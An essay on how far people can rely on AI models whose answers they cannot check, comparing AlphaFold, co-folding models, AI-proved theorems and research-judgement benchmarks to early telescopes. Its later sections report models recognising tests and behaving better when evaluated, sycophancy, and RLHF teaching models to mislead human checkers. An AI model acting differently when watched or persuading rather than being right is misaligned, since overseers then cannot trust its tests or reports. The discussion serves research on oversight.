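AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match an experimental structure. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores of 70 or more indicate at least moderate confidence.

The confidence score comes from the same model as the prediction, so it is not an independent check. But people can test it against experimental structures. DeepMind did so and found a correlation of 0.76 between the estimated and actual accuracy.

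Terwilliger and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using structures that experimenters released between December 2021 and May 2022. They kept the 102 with the best data and compared AlphaFold's predictions with both the X-ray data and the models that the experimenters built from the data. For reference, they also measured how much the same protein's structure differs between two kinds of crystal. Distances below are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.

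| Confidence score | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But one in ten amino acids with scores above 90 was more than 2 Å out of place, twice the share found when two crystals of the same protein are compared. Some of these errors are not failures of the score, because it covers only an amino acid's position relative to those near it. If a prediction has the right shape for each half of a protein but the wrong angle between them, the scores can be accurate for both halves even though many atoms are far from their true positions.

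Terwilliger and colleagues also ran a more local test on the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the main chain. They attached the predicted side chains to the experimental main chain, so that distortions in the predicted main chain would not affect the comparison. Among amino acids with scores of at least 70, 20 per cent of side chains differed substantially from the experimental model, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the X-ray data. For two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Amino acids that the experimenters had discussed by name, usually because they matter to what the protein does, were wrong just as often, in 53 of 733 cases.

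AlphaFold's predictions were the starting point for processing the X-ray data in this study, and the experimenters' models played no part. Any bias should therefore have favoured AlphaFold, yet the data agreed much better with the experimenters' models.

### Order where there is none

Some proteins, and long stretches of many others, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold still has to assign positions to their atoms, but it usually gives these regions low scores. In its predictions for all human proteins, 42 per cent of amino acids score below 70, and Terwilliger and colleagues think many of these belong to disordered regions. A low score in such a region is a useful warning, and Riccioli had no such warning about the stars he saw through his telescope.

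The warning sometimes fails. The 2025 review *AlphaFold3* describes a test on invented proteins, each made of one short sequence repeated perfectly. AlphaFold 2 often predicted regular coils called β-solenoids for them and gave these high scores, although the shapes were biologically implausible. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicted fewer of these coils and scored them lower.

Other proteins switch between two shapes. In a test with 92 of these, researchers generated more than 280,000 predictions with AlphaFold 3 and got the switched shape right for only 7, often apparently because that shape was in the training data. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* adds that AlphaFold sometimes predicts structures that are too rigid, and attributes this to an archive dominated by crystal structures. Flexible proteins rarely form crystals, so AlphaFold had few to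 learn from.

### Small molecules in protein pockets

Most medicines are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a *ligand* and its position in the pocket its *pose*. AlphaFold 3 and competing models, such as Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix, predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together, which is known as *co-folding*.

A fair test for this task is harder to find. CASP's organisers obtained unpublished structures from drug companies for their 2024 round, but there were few of them, and the public archive already held very similar ones. A blind contest keeps competitors from looking up the answer, but the answer may still be close to a structure in the model's training data.

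Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, therefore measured how familiar each test case was. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 structures released after the training data of four leading models ended in September 2021. For each one they searched the earlier archive for the closest match and calculated

similarity = share of the pocket that matches × overlap of the two ligand poses

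on a scale from 0 to 100. If 80 per cent of the pocket matches and the poses overlap by half, the similarity is 40. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position, on average over its atoms, and its contacts with the protein were right too.

All four models did much worse as similarity fell, and Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that they "largely memorize ligand poses". To test whether unfamiliar cases are simply harder, the researchers used docking, an older method that tries out positions for the ligand and scores each with approximate physics. Given the true shape of the pocket, docking did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training structure and adjusting it slightly did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on familiar cases.

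More training data did not solve the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional structures, which made more of the test cases familiar, but it did no better than its predecessor on the unfamiliar ones. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that, for 90 ligands with similarities below 20, AlphaFold 3 got 29 per cent right, ESMFold2 28, Protenix 21 and OpenDDE 16. Over the whole benchmark, seven co-folding models averaged about 60 per cent. BioAtlas' *Induced-fit co-folding beyond familiar targets* (2026) describes IsoDDE, a newer system trained to predict how a protein changes shape around its ligand. The paper warns that claims about unfamiliar cases depend strongly on how the benchmark was built.

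These results are consistent with what Jumper said, which was about the folds of proteins. In Runs N' Poses, too, the models usually got the protein right and found the pocket, but they failed when a ligand sat in a familiar kind of pocket in an unfamiliar way. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a family of receptors that many drugs act on. For branches of the family absent from its training data, Boltz generally predicted the main chain well but could misplace the ligand badly. Physics-based refinement then corrected the poses. Most of the team work for Schrödinger, which sells software for such refinement, so they had an interest in this result.

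### Filling the pocket

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked what co-folding models would do if a pocket could no longer hold its ligand. They used CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They changed the eleven amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in each pocket.

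| Change to the eleven amino acids | ATP in the pocket, by simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| All replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | ATP in much the same pose |
| All replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water | 0% | ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping other atoms |
| Each replaced by a very different amino acid | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

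The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation also left ATP in the pocket much of the time. The other two results are much stronger evidence, since atoms can't occupy the same space.

Masters and colleagues then made the same changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among complexes with confidence scores above 80, it put the ligand in the right place in 78 per cent of cases before the changes and still put it there in 42 to 52 per cent afterwards, depending on the change. The damage therefore altered many of its predictions, but far from all.

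One suggested explanation is that these models rely heavily on related sequences, and a search with a slightly altered sequence finds the same relatives as before. Most of the input therefore still describes the original, working pocket.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* extends the idea to whole proteins. The researchers changed between 5 and 70 per cent of the amino acids in 200 sequences, choosing changes meant to be as disruptive as possible, and found that AlphaFold kept predicting structures that the mutations should have destroyed. This is consistent with AlphaFold's good record on natural proteins. Evolution has mostly removed sequences that don't fold, so a model that treats every sequence as foldable will rarely be wrong about a natural one.

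The models seem to do more than memorise. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled both the rare and the common shapes that Boltz-2 can produce. The samples included physically reasonable movements, but Boltz-2 favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data.

### A test on 489 unpublished structures

The best evidence in favour of co-folding comes from a drug project at the University of California, San Francisco. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) draws on previously unpublished crystal structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Of these structures, 489 were clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70 per cent of the ligands within 2 Å of the true pose, compared with 53 per cent for Boltz-2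 and 40 per cent for a docking program. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on ligands that looked unlike any in its training data.

This result and Runs N' Poses seem to conflict because the two studies measured different kinds of novelty. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared the ligand's pose and the pocket around it. Up to 326 of the Kim team's own structures of the Mac1 pocket were public before the models' training data ended, so the test shows that co-folding can handle new ligands in a well-studied pocket. That is useful to chemists who are improving a drug, but it is little evidence of how co-folding performs on new pockets.

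The models also placed ligands correctly while getting the protein around them wrong. Twenty ligands had pushed a loop of Mac1 open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* (Obendorf, Doering and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch in four models and two other protein families. A correct ligand pose is therefore poor evidence that the rest of the predicted structure is right. Riccioli's telescope similarly gave the right position for Sirius but the wrong width.

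A confidence score that works for one question also may not work for another. When one correct and one incorrect Mac1 pose were picked at random, AlphaFold 3's score was higher for the correct one about 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Kim and colleagues then tested whether the score could separate molecules that bind from those that don't, using molecules that docking had suggested for three other proteins. The corresponding figures were 61, 56 and 46 per cent. Docking did better on all three, though it had an advantage because it had been used to choose the molecules.

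### When 25 predictions agree

Co-folding models start from random noise, so they can give a different answer each time. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, took 25 predictions per case from each of seven models and measured how closely they agreed. For each predicted pose they found the distances to the three most similar ones, and then calculated

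agreement = *f* × (1 − *ν* / 2 Å)

where *f* is the share of these distances below 2 Å and *ν* is the average of that share. If 80 per cent are below 2 Å and average 0.5 Å, the agreement is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Agreement among the 25 predictions was a better guide to correctness than the model's own confidence scores, even though all 25 come from one model and share its faults, as telescopes of the same design do. In the tenth of cases with the most agreement, 96 per cent of the top-ranked predictions were correct, against 6 per cent in the tenth with the least. Agreement also worked as a guide on cases unlike the training data. Where agreement was high and similarity low, 169 of 205 top predictions were correct, compared with 65 of 212 where similarity was high and agreement low.

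The spread of the predictions seems to show how strongly the model favours one answer, but it cannot show that the answer is right. Even when all 25 poses lay within 0.5 Å of one another, about 7 per cent were wrong. Broster and colleagues could measure this error rate only because they had the experimental structures.

Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. In the Mac1 test, the sizes of AlphaFold 3's errors had a correlation of 0.72 with Chai-1's and 0.45 with docking's. Some of this correlation arises because certain ligands are hard for every method. Still, when AlphaFold 3 and a docking program agree, that is probably stronger evidence than when AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 agree, just as agreement between two different kinds of telescope would have been stronger evidence in 1610 than agreement between two of the same kind.

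### Experiment as a slow check

People tested AlphaFold on known structures and then relied on it for unknown ones, and for the folds of single, natural proteins they have mostly been right to do so. Using the same model for both isn't enough to justify that trust, because the same model also predicts ligand poses and does badly on unfamiliar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues offer a better reason. AlphaFold 2 could draw on billions of protein sequences, which gave it clues to a protein's shape even when the archive held no similar structure. It did worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack such clues. Co-folding models have no comparable source of information about how ligands bind.

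The important boundary is therefore where the models' reliability changes, not between published structures and the unpublished ones used in a blind contest. People had to discover where that was, as they did with the star discs. This took a few years instead of two centuries because crystallographers kept producing structures that could show the models to be wrong.

The structures used for testing are not a random sample of proteins. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86 per cent of amino acids had confidence scores above 90, compared with only 36 per cent in all human proteins. Error rates from proteins that crystallise well will therefore understate AlphaFold's errors on other proteins, unless people take the scores into account. Crystals also can't reveal every fault, since a model that learned from crystals may share their bias towards rigid shapes. Magnetic resonance provides a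 more independent check because it can measure distances within proteins that are not in a crystal.

Crystallographers now often begin with an AlphaFold prediction, which could make their structures a less independent check on AlphaFold. If the X-ray data are unclear in some region and the experimenter leaves the predicted atoms in place, the finished structure will agree with AlphaFold there without having tested it. Later models may then be trained on that structure.

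## Language models on questions that experts cannot yet answer

Crystallographers can find out in months or years whether AlphaFold got a protein's shape right. People also ask language models, the AI models behind chatbots, questions that no laboratory can settle. How much they have to trust the model depends on what other ways they have to catch a wrong answer. A computer program can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a physicist can redo a calculation. But someone who asks which of two research projects is more worthwhile has little to compare the answer with except other people's opinions.

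### Proofs that a program can check

In November 2026 AI models at Anthropic, and then at OpenAI, proved a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. It compares two numbers that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the two numbers are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with ten rows and ten columns, the permanent is a sum of 3,628,800 products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, and this allows a shortcut that takes under a thousand steps. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that Anthropic's proof rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent. For a table with *n* rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

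2^(*k* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *k*. Any polynomial, such as *n*^5, can be written as 2^(5 log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes every fixed multiple of log *n*, no polynomial number of steps is enough.

Anthropic released the proof in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can read. A small core program in Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. This check is independent in the strict sense, because the result does not depend on who or what produced the proof, or how.

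People therefore don't have to infer a model's reliability on new theorems from its success on old ones. They do have to make that inference about Lean itself, but they have a much better reason than "it's the same glass". A telescope's lens bent all light in the same way, yet it showed churches with good outlines and stars as false discs. Lean's core applies the same rules to every step of every proof, however famous or difficult the theorem is. The core could contain a programming mistake, but it is short enough for people to read, and programmers have written separate checkers to compare it with.

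The length of a proof matters much less than it used to. Fortnow and his co-blogger Bill Gasarch mention a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote out in Lean its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Fortnow says that he no longer reads such proofs to find out whether the theorems are true, and that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques.

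The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In a forum discussion titled *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an employee of Harmonic, which makes an AI prover, wrote that once a proof is in Lean, there is no doubt that it is correct, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly".

It is easy to make such mistakes when stating a theorem in Lean. When Lean subtracts a whole number from a smaller one, it returns zero unless the user specifies a number type that includes negatives, so a formula that looks ordinary may mean something else. For VP ≠ VNP, the definition must let a calculation reuse its intermediate results any number of times. Without this, Lean would correctly accept a proof of a weaker theorem, which a careless reader might mistake for VP ≠ VNP.

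The statement is much easier to check than the proof, because the statement and its definitions are short. People can also test the definitions on familiar cases. For example, mathematicians know that the determinant belongs to VP, so anyone who doubts a formal definition of VP can try to prove this fact using that definition.

Experts can also check an AI proof by reading it. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent several weeks doing almost nothing but studying OpenAI's proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. She had worked on the problem since about 2009, and she studied the proof with Khot and other specialists. Readers can miss a gap that Lean would catch, but they notice at once if a proof is about the wrong statement, and they learn how the proof works.

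Some specialists already accept proofs before reading them. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once, but left a stronger version open. When OpenAI's proof of the stronger version appeared, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct, since there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". He was relying on hearsay about the check, but anyone with the file can rerun it.

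### When the answer key is wrong

Most physics calculations produce a number without a machine-checked proof. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems whose answers were easy to verify but hard to guess. Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem required redoing a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime in four dimensions, which took an author of the original paper about a day.

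The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents, which are language models with tools for tasks such as running code. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without, and the researchers graded only the final answers.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
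| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost less than three dollars per problem. It failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved that problem either. The weaker agents made cruder mistakes. On the four-dimensional problem, Gemini and GLM copied formulas that hold only in five dimensions. The resulting numbers looked ordinary, so a user without the answer key would have had to read the working to notice the error.

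Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

These corrections are good evidence because the answers were long decimals or strings of whole numbers, so a corrected calculation would hardly ever match Astra's answer by luck. The specialists had also found specific mistakes in their own work. If a physicist has dropped a factor of two, other physicists can see that the step is wrong without knowing what any AI model answered.

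However, the researchers had reason to recheck an answer only when Astra and the answer key disagreed. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. A specialist who knows Astra's answer may also stop looking for errors as soon as the two answers match. Kepler avoided a similar problem by having his observers draw Jupiter's moons before they compared notes. Similarly, a second specialist could have solved the disputed problems without seeing either answer. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the answer key was not always independent of AI.

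The telescope is a precedent in physics for an instrument that corrects the source people used to test it. Astronomers were right to believe it over the naked eye about the widths of planets, but this also encouraged them to believe it, wrongly, about the widths of stars. Astra's corrections likewise support trust in its answers to similar problems. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that known techniques can solve them once somebody has stated them precisely.

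The 50 problems were not a random sample of such calculations, since the organisers invited people they knew, and some fields produce clear numerical answers more readily than others. If the sample had been random, a score of 49 would put Astra's true success rate between about 89 and 99.9 per cent. Answer keys are also a problem beyond this test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations and showed that models had nearly mastered some leading tests.

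A correct number can also come from a bad argument, so *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 problems based on published physics research, assesses derivations too. It finds that some failures come from missing arguments and from the structure of the theory. Assessing derivations matters more when nobody has an answer key, because readers can then check only the argument.

### Choosing between research proposals

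Someone has to decide that a calculation is worth doing before anyone does it. Chandra and colleagues say that when they ask agents for new problems, the agents focus on details that people may find uninteresting. They acknowledge that this is only their experience, which they cannot quantify.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a similar kind of judgement by asking models to choose between proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. No experiment had shown which proposals were better, so it used the preferences of people in the field as the answer key.

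They started with 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted them. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 such questions, 135 in total. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

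Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final test used only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

To estimate how well people would do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. For each pair, they drew one such score at random for each proposal and picked the proposal with the higher score. This pick matched the answer key 77 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of the time on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

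The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 was barely above that range and nearly all the other models were within it. The true range is probably wider, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall average implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. The researchers told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but models still relied on this in 42 per cent of their written reasons for choices between proposals from the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models did 17 points better on those pairs. A consistent habit like this can push a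 score below the 50 per cent that guessing would average.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Strong results on those tests therefore did not predict strong results on this one.

Baig and colleagues also found one fault without using anyone's preferences. When they showed a model the same two proposals in the opposite order, the probability it gave for its choice changed by as much as 25 percentage points. The order cannot affect which proposal is better, so a model that changes its choice must be wrong at least once. William Herschel exposed false star discs in much the same way, by changing the opening of his telescope.

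None of this shows that the researchers' preferences were right. A model that recognised good research they had overlooked would lose points for it. In the physics test, the specialists settled such disagreements by finding a faulty step in their own work, but a preference between two proposals has no steps to check. To settle that kind of disagreement, somebody would have to carry out both projects, and people might still disagree about which had taught them more.

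The researchers also had only 90 minutes to give their first scores to 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The low agreement before the discussions supports this view, and people with a week for each proposal might have produced a different answer key.

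*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI agents' ideas with papers that appeared after a cutoff date, rather than relying on opinions. It treats those papers as a record of what the field chose to study. But a field can choose badly, and the paper says explicitly that matching its choices is not the same as scientific merit. In a separate blinded study, experts compared AI ideas that matched none of the later papers with human papers that the AI ideas had not anticipated. They judged the AI ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed. The models' ideas therefore seem weaker as well as different, though this too relies on experts' opinions.

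Models do much better when an experiment can show who chose well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and people fixed research problems, let them decide which experiments to run, and measured how much computing each model or person needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. "Research judgement" includes some skills that can be tested by their results and others that cannot yet be tested that way, and a good score on the testable skills is weak evidence about the others.

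Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two topped its index of benchmark results.

### Hiding the answers on purpose

The academicians in Florence knew that their model of Saturn had an unbroken ring, and they asked people who did not know this to draw it. Researchers have used a similar arrangement to study what happens when an AI model can answer questions that its supervisor cannot. They choose questions with known answers, withhold those answers from the supervisor, and use them only to score the results.

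In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, many of which were wrong. If GPT-4 simply copied the labels, it would repeat the weak model's mistakes. But the labels might be enough to show it which task people wanted, and it could then use abilities it already had.

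The researchers measured the outcome as

gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

where *W* is the weak supervisor's score, *S* the strong model's score after training on the weak labels, and *C* its score after training on correct ones. If *W* is 60 per cent, *S* 75 and *C* 90, the strong model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 usually did better than its supervisor. On language tasks it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers also trained it to be more confident in its own answers. It recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

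In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as university science. The models often did almost as well as models trained on hard questions.

By 2026 AI agents were looking for better training methods. Intelligibberish (2026) reports that two researchers at Anthropic worked for seven days on a weak-to-strong problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap, while nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. These results come from only one problem. When someone tries many methods and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score may come from the method happening to suit the test, so it still has to be tried on new tasks.

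These experiments are better evidence than an argument from continuity because they test transfer directly. Hase and colleagues counted correct answers to see whether training on school science carried over to university science, rather than assuming it would. Such experiments can also show where transfer is poor, as Burns and colleagues found with people's preferences between chatbot replies.

But somebody has to know the hidden answers. A model that answers university science questions after training on school questions was probably also trained on university textbooks. The school questions may only have shown it what kind of answer to give, while the knowledge came from people who had already worked out the answers. No textbook contains the answer to a question that nobody has answered. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this difference between their experiment and the future case that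 interested them. They also warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a weak model's errors.

The formula has the same limitation, because all three scores needed to calculate the gap recovered require the correct answers. On a question that nobody can answer, researchers cannot tell whether a model has surpassed its supervisor or only disagrees with it.

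Researchers could learn more by recording a model's answers to questions that are still open and marking the answers once proofs or experiments arrive. VP ≠ VNP would have been a poor choice, because most experts believed it and a model could have been right just by repeating them. Aaronson mentions a better one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that some logic puzzles cannot be solved much faster than by trying an enormous number of combinations. Many computer scientists relied on it until OpenAI refuted it in 2026, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have been wrong.

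Another example is the multiplication of square tables of numbers. Many experts hoped that tables with *n* rows could be multiplied in almost as few as *n*^2 steps. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method that takes about *n*^2.25 steps, and a month later the company proved that no method using only ordinary arithmetic can do better. Gasarch had thought that 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Researchers would need many such surprises to estimate how often a model is right when the experts are wrong.

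For some questions, waiting does not reveal the answer. For example, a laboratory choosing between two research proposals usually carries out only one, so it never learns how the other would have turned out.

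## How a trained model differs from a lens

A laboratory that lets a model choose between two proposals usually cannot check the choice, so it has to rely on the model's record on other questions. Observers who relied on a telescope's record had at least used the same glass for ships and for stars. A language model is similar in that it uses the same stored numbers to calculate every answer from the words of the question. To train the model, developers run a program that adjusts billions of these numbers until the model's outputs fit a huge collection of examples. They then leave the numbers unchanged until they release a new version.

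The continuity premise that Magnus added to the Galilean strategy seems to hold for a trained model too. But the fact that the glass was the same was a weak reason to trust even a telescope, and some features of a trained model make the equivalent reason weaker still.

### Learned answers and learned methods

Suppose one child has memorized the multiplication tables and another has learned how to multiply. Both can say that 7 × 8 is 56, but only the second can work out 17 × 18. A teacher who asks only questions from the tables can't tell them apart. Similarly, the numbers stored in a language model may encode a method, remembered answers or both. The mixture can vary from one question to the next, even though the arithmetic inside the model is the same each time.

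Developers usually test a model on examples held out of its training. If these were drawn at random from the same collection as the training examples, a good score is a good guide to how the model will handle further questions of the same kind. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains why it is a poor guide to other kinds. Training can produce many different models that score equally well on the test but may behave very differently in use. Also, in many fields each kind of unusual case is rare but such cases are common overall, so a test can include many of them and still miss most of the kinds that turn up later. In tests, for example, AlphaFold 3 and its rivals placed ligands less accurately in pockets that were less like those in their training data.

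A lens has a limited range too, so this is partly a difference of degree. But Abbe's theory let microscopists calculate the finest detail a lens could show, and nobody has a formula for the range of a language model.

A better reply is that models can go well beyond what they learned from, as OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. But the refutation doesn't show how often they succeed. People know about it because they could check it, and a model that goes equally far beyond its sources on a question whose answer no one can check may be wrong.

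### Questions the model has already seen

The academicians in Florence printed meaningless text so that nobody could recite it from memory. Developers of language models have a harder time preventing this, because the models learn from much of the public internet, which includes many tests and their answers. Researchers call this problem *contamination*, and it means that a test measures memory to an unknown extent.

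*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, estimated the probabilities of events. On some questions a model was almost certain of the outcome, as one would expect if the outcome had been in its training data. The researchers screened for such leaks and kept 414 of their 568 questions, excluding more than a quarter as possible leaks.

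The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand school arithmetic problems to match a public set that developers had used for years. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about as well on both sets. Contamination therefore doesn't account for the abilities of the best models, and their later success on unpublished physics problems supports the same conclusion. However, new questions can still be near copies of old ones, as with the ligands.

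Contamination matters for transfer because it can raise a model's score only on settled questions. The training data may include the answers to those, but it can't include the right answer to a question that nobody has answered (though it may include a popular wrong one). If memorized answers have raised the model's score on settled questions, it will do worse on open ones even if they are no harder.

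### Signs that a model recognises a test

A telescope produced the same image whether its owner was testing it or using it, but a language model sometimes produces different outputs when it is being tested, because tests are often recognizable as tests. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, described this in 2025 and 2026. In some tests, models have written that the situation looked artificial or that somebody seemed to be testing them.

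Models can also pick out tests when asked. Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and ordinary use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). The best models told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did.

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it usually does. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to recognising artificial situations. The model then behaved somewhat worse in some tests, so its good conduct in those tests had depended partly on recognising them.

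The problem is smaller for factual questions, because recognising a physics problem as a test does not supply the answer. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 are good evidence of ability whether or not it recognised the test. Recognition matters more for things a model can do whenever they seem called for, such as admitting uncertainty or reporting that a calculation failed. Someone with an open question depends heavily on these habits, since nothing else will reveal a bad answer. Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, and they can estimate how much recognition matters through experiments like Anthropic's. But an open question may itself contain clues that nobody has an answer key, and a model, unlike a lens, could respond to them.

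### Rewards for answers that people like

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by rewarding some answers over others. The rewards often come from people, who compare two answers and pick the one they think is better. Training then makes similar answers more likely. This rewards truth when people can tell which answer is true, but otherwise it rewards whatever persuades or pleases them.

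One well-known result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter and agree with users. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) lists it among the considerations that bear on when people may rely on what a model says. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

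Flattery is easy to notice, but training on human feedback (RLHF) can also make wrong answers harder to spot, which is more worrying. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes experiments in which people had only a few minutes to check each answer to difficult reading questions and programming problems. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved more of its answers, although it was not correct more often, and they were more likely to accept wrong ones.

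When a program can check a model's answers, developers can reward a proof only if Lean accepts it, or software only if it passes its tests, so how convincing the answer looks makes no difference. Some of what a model learns this way may carry over to other questions, as it did when Hase and colleagues trained models on school science and tested them on university science.

But this response is available only for questions whose answers people can check, because developers can't reward correctness without checking. For other questions, they have to reward approval or nothing. Lens makers, by contrast, grind a lens the same way whether or not people can inspect the objects it will be used to view. So there is a specific reason to think that whether people can check a language model's answers affects how reliable those answers are, and a defender of the Galilean strategy has to address it.

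### How often models make the same mistake

Someone who doubts one model's answer can ask several others. Different companies train their models separately, so agreement between them looks like agreement between independent instruments. Since 2025, researchers have measured how independent the models are.

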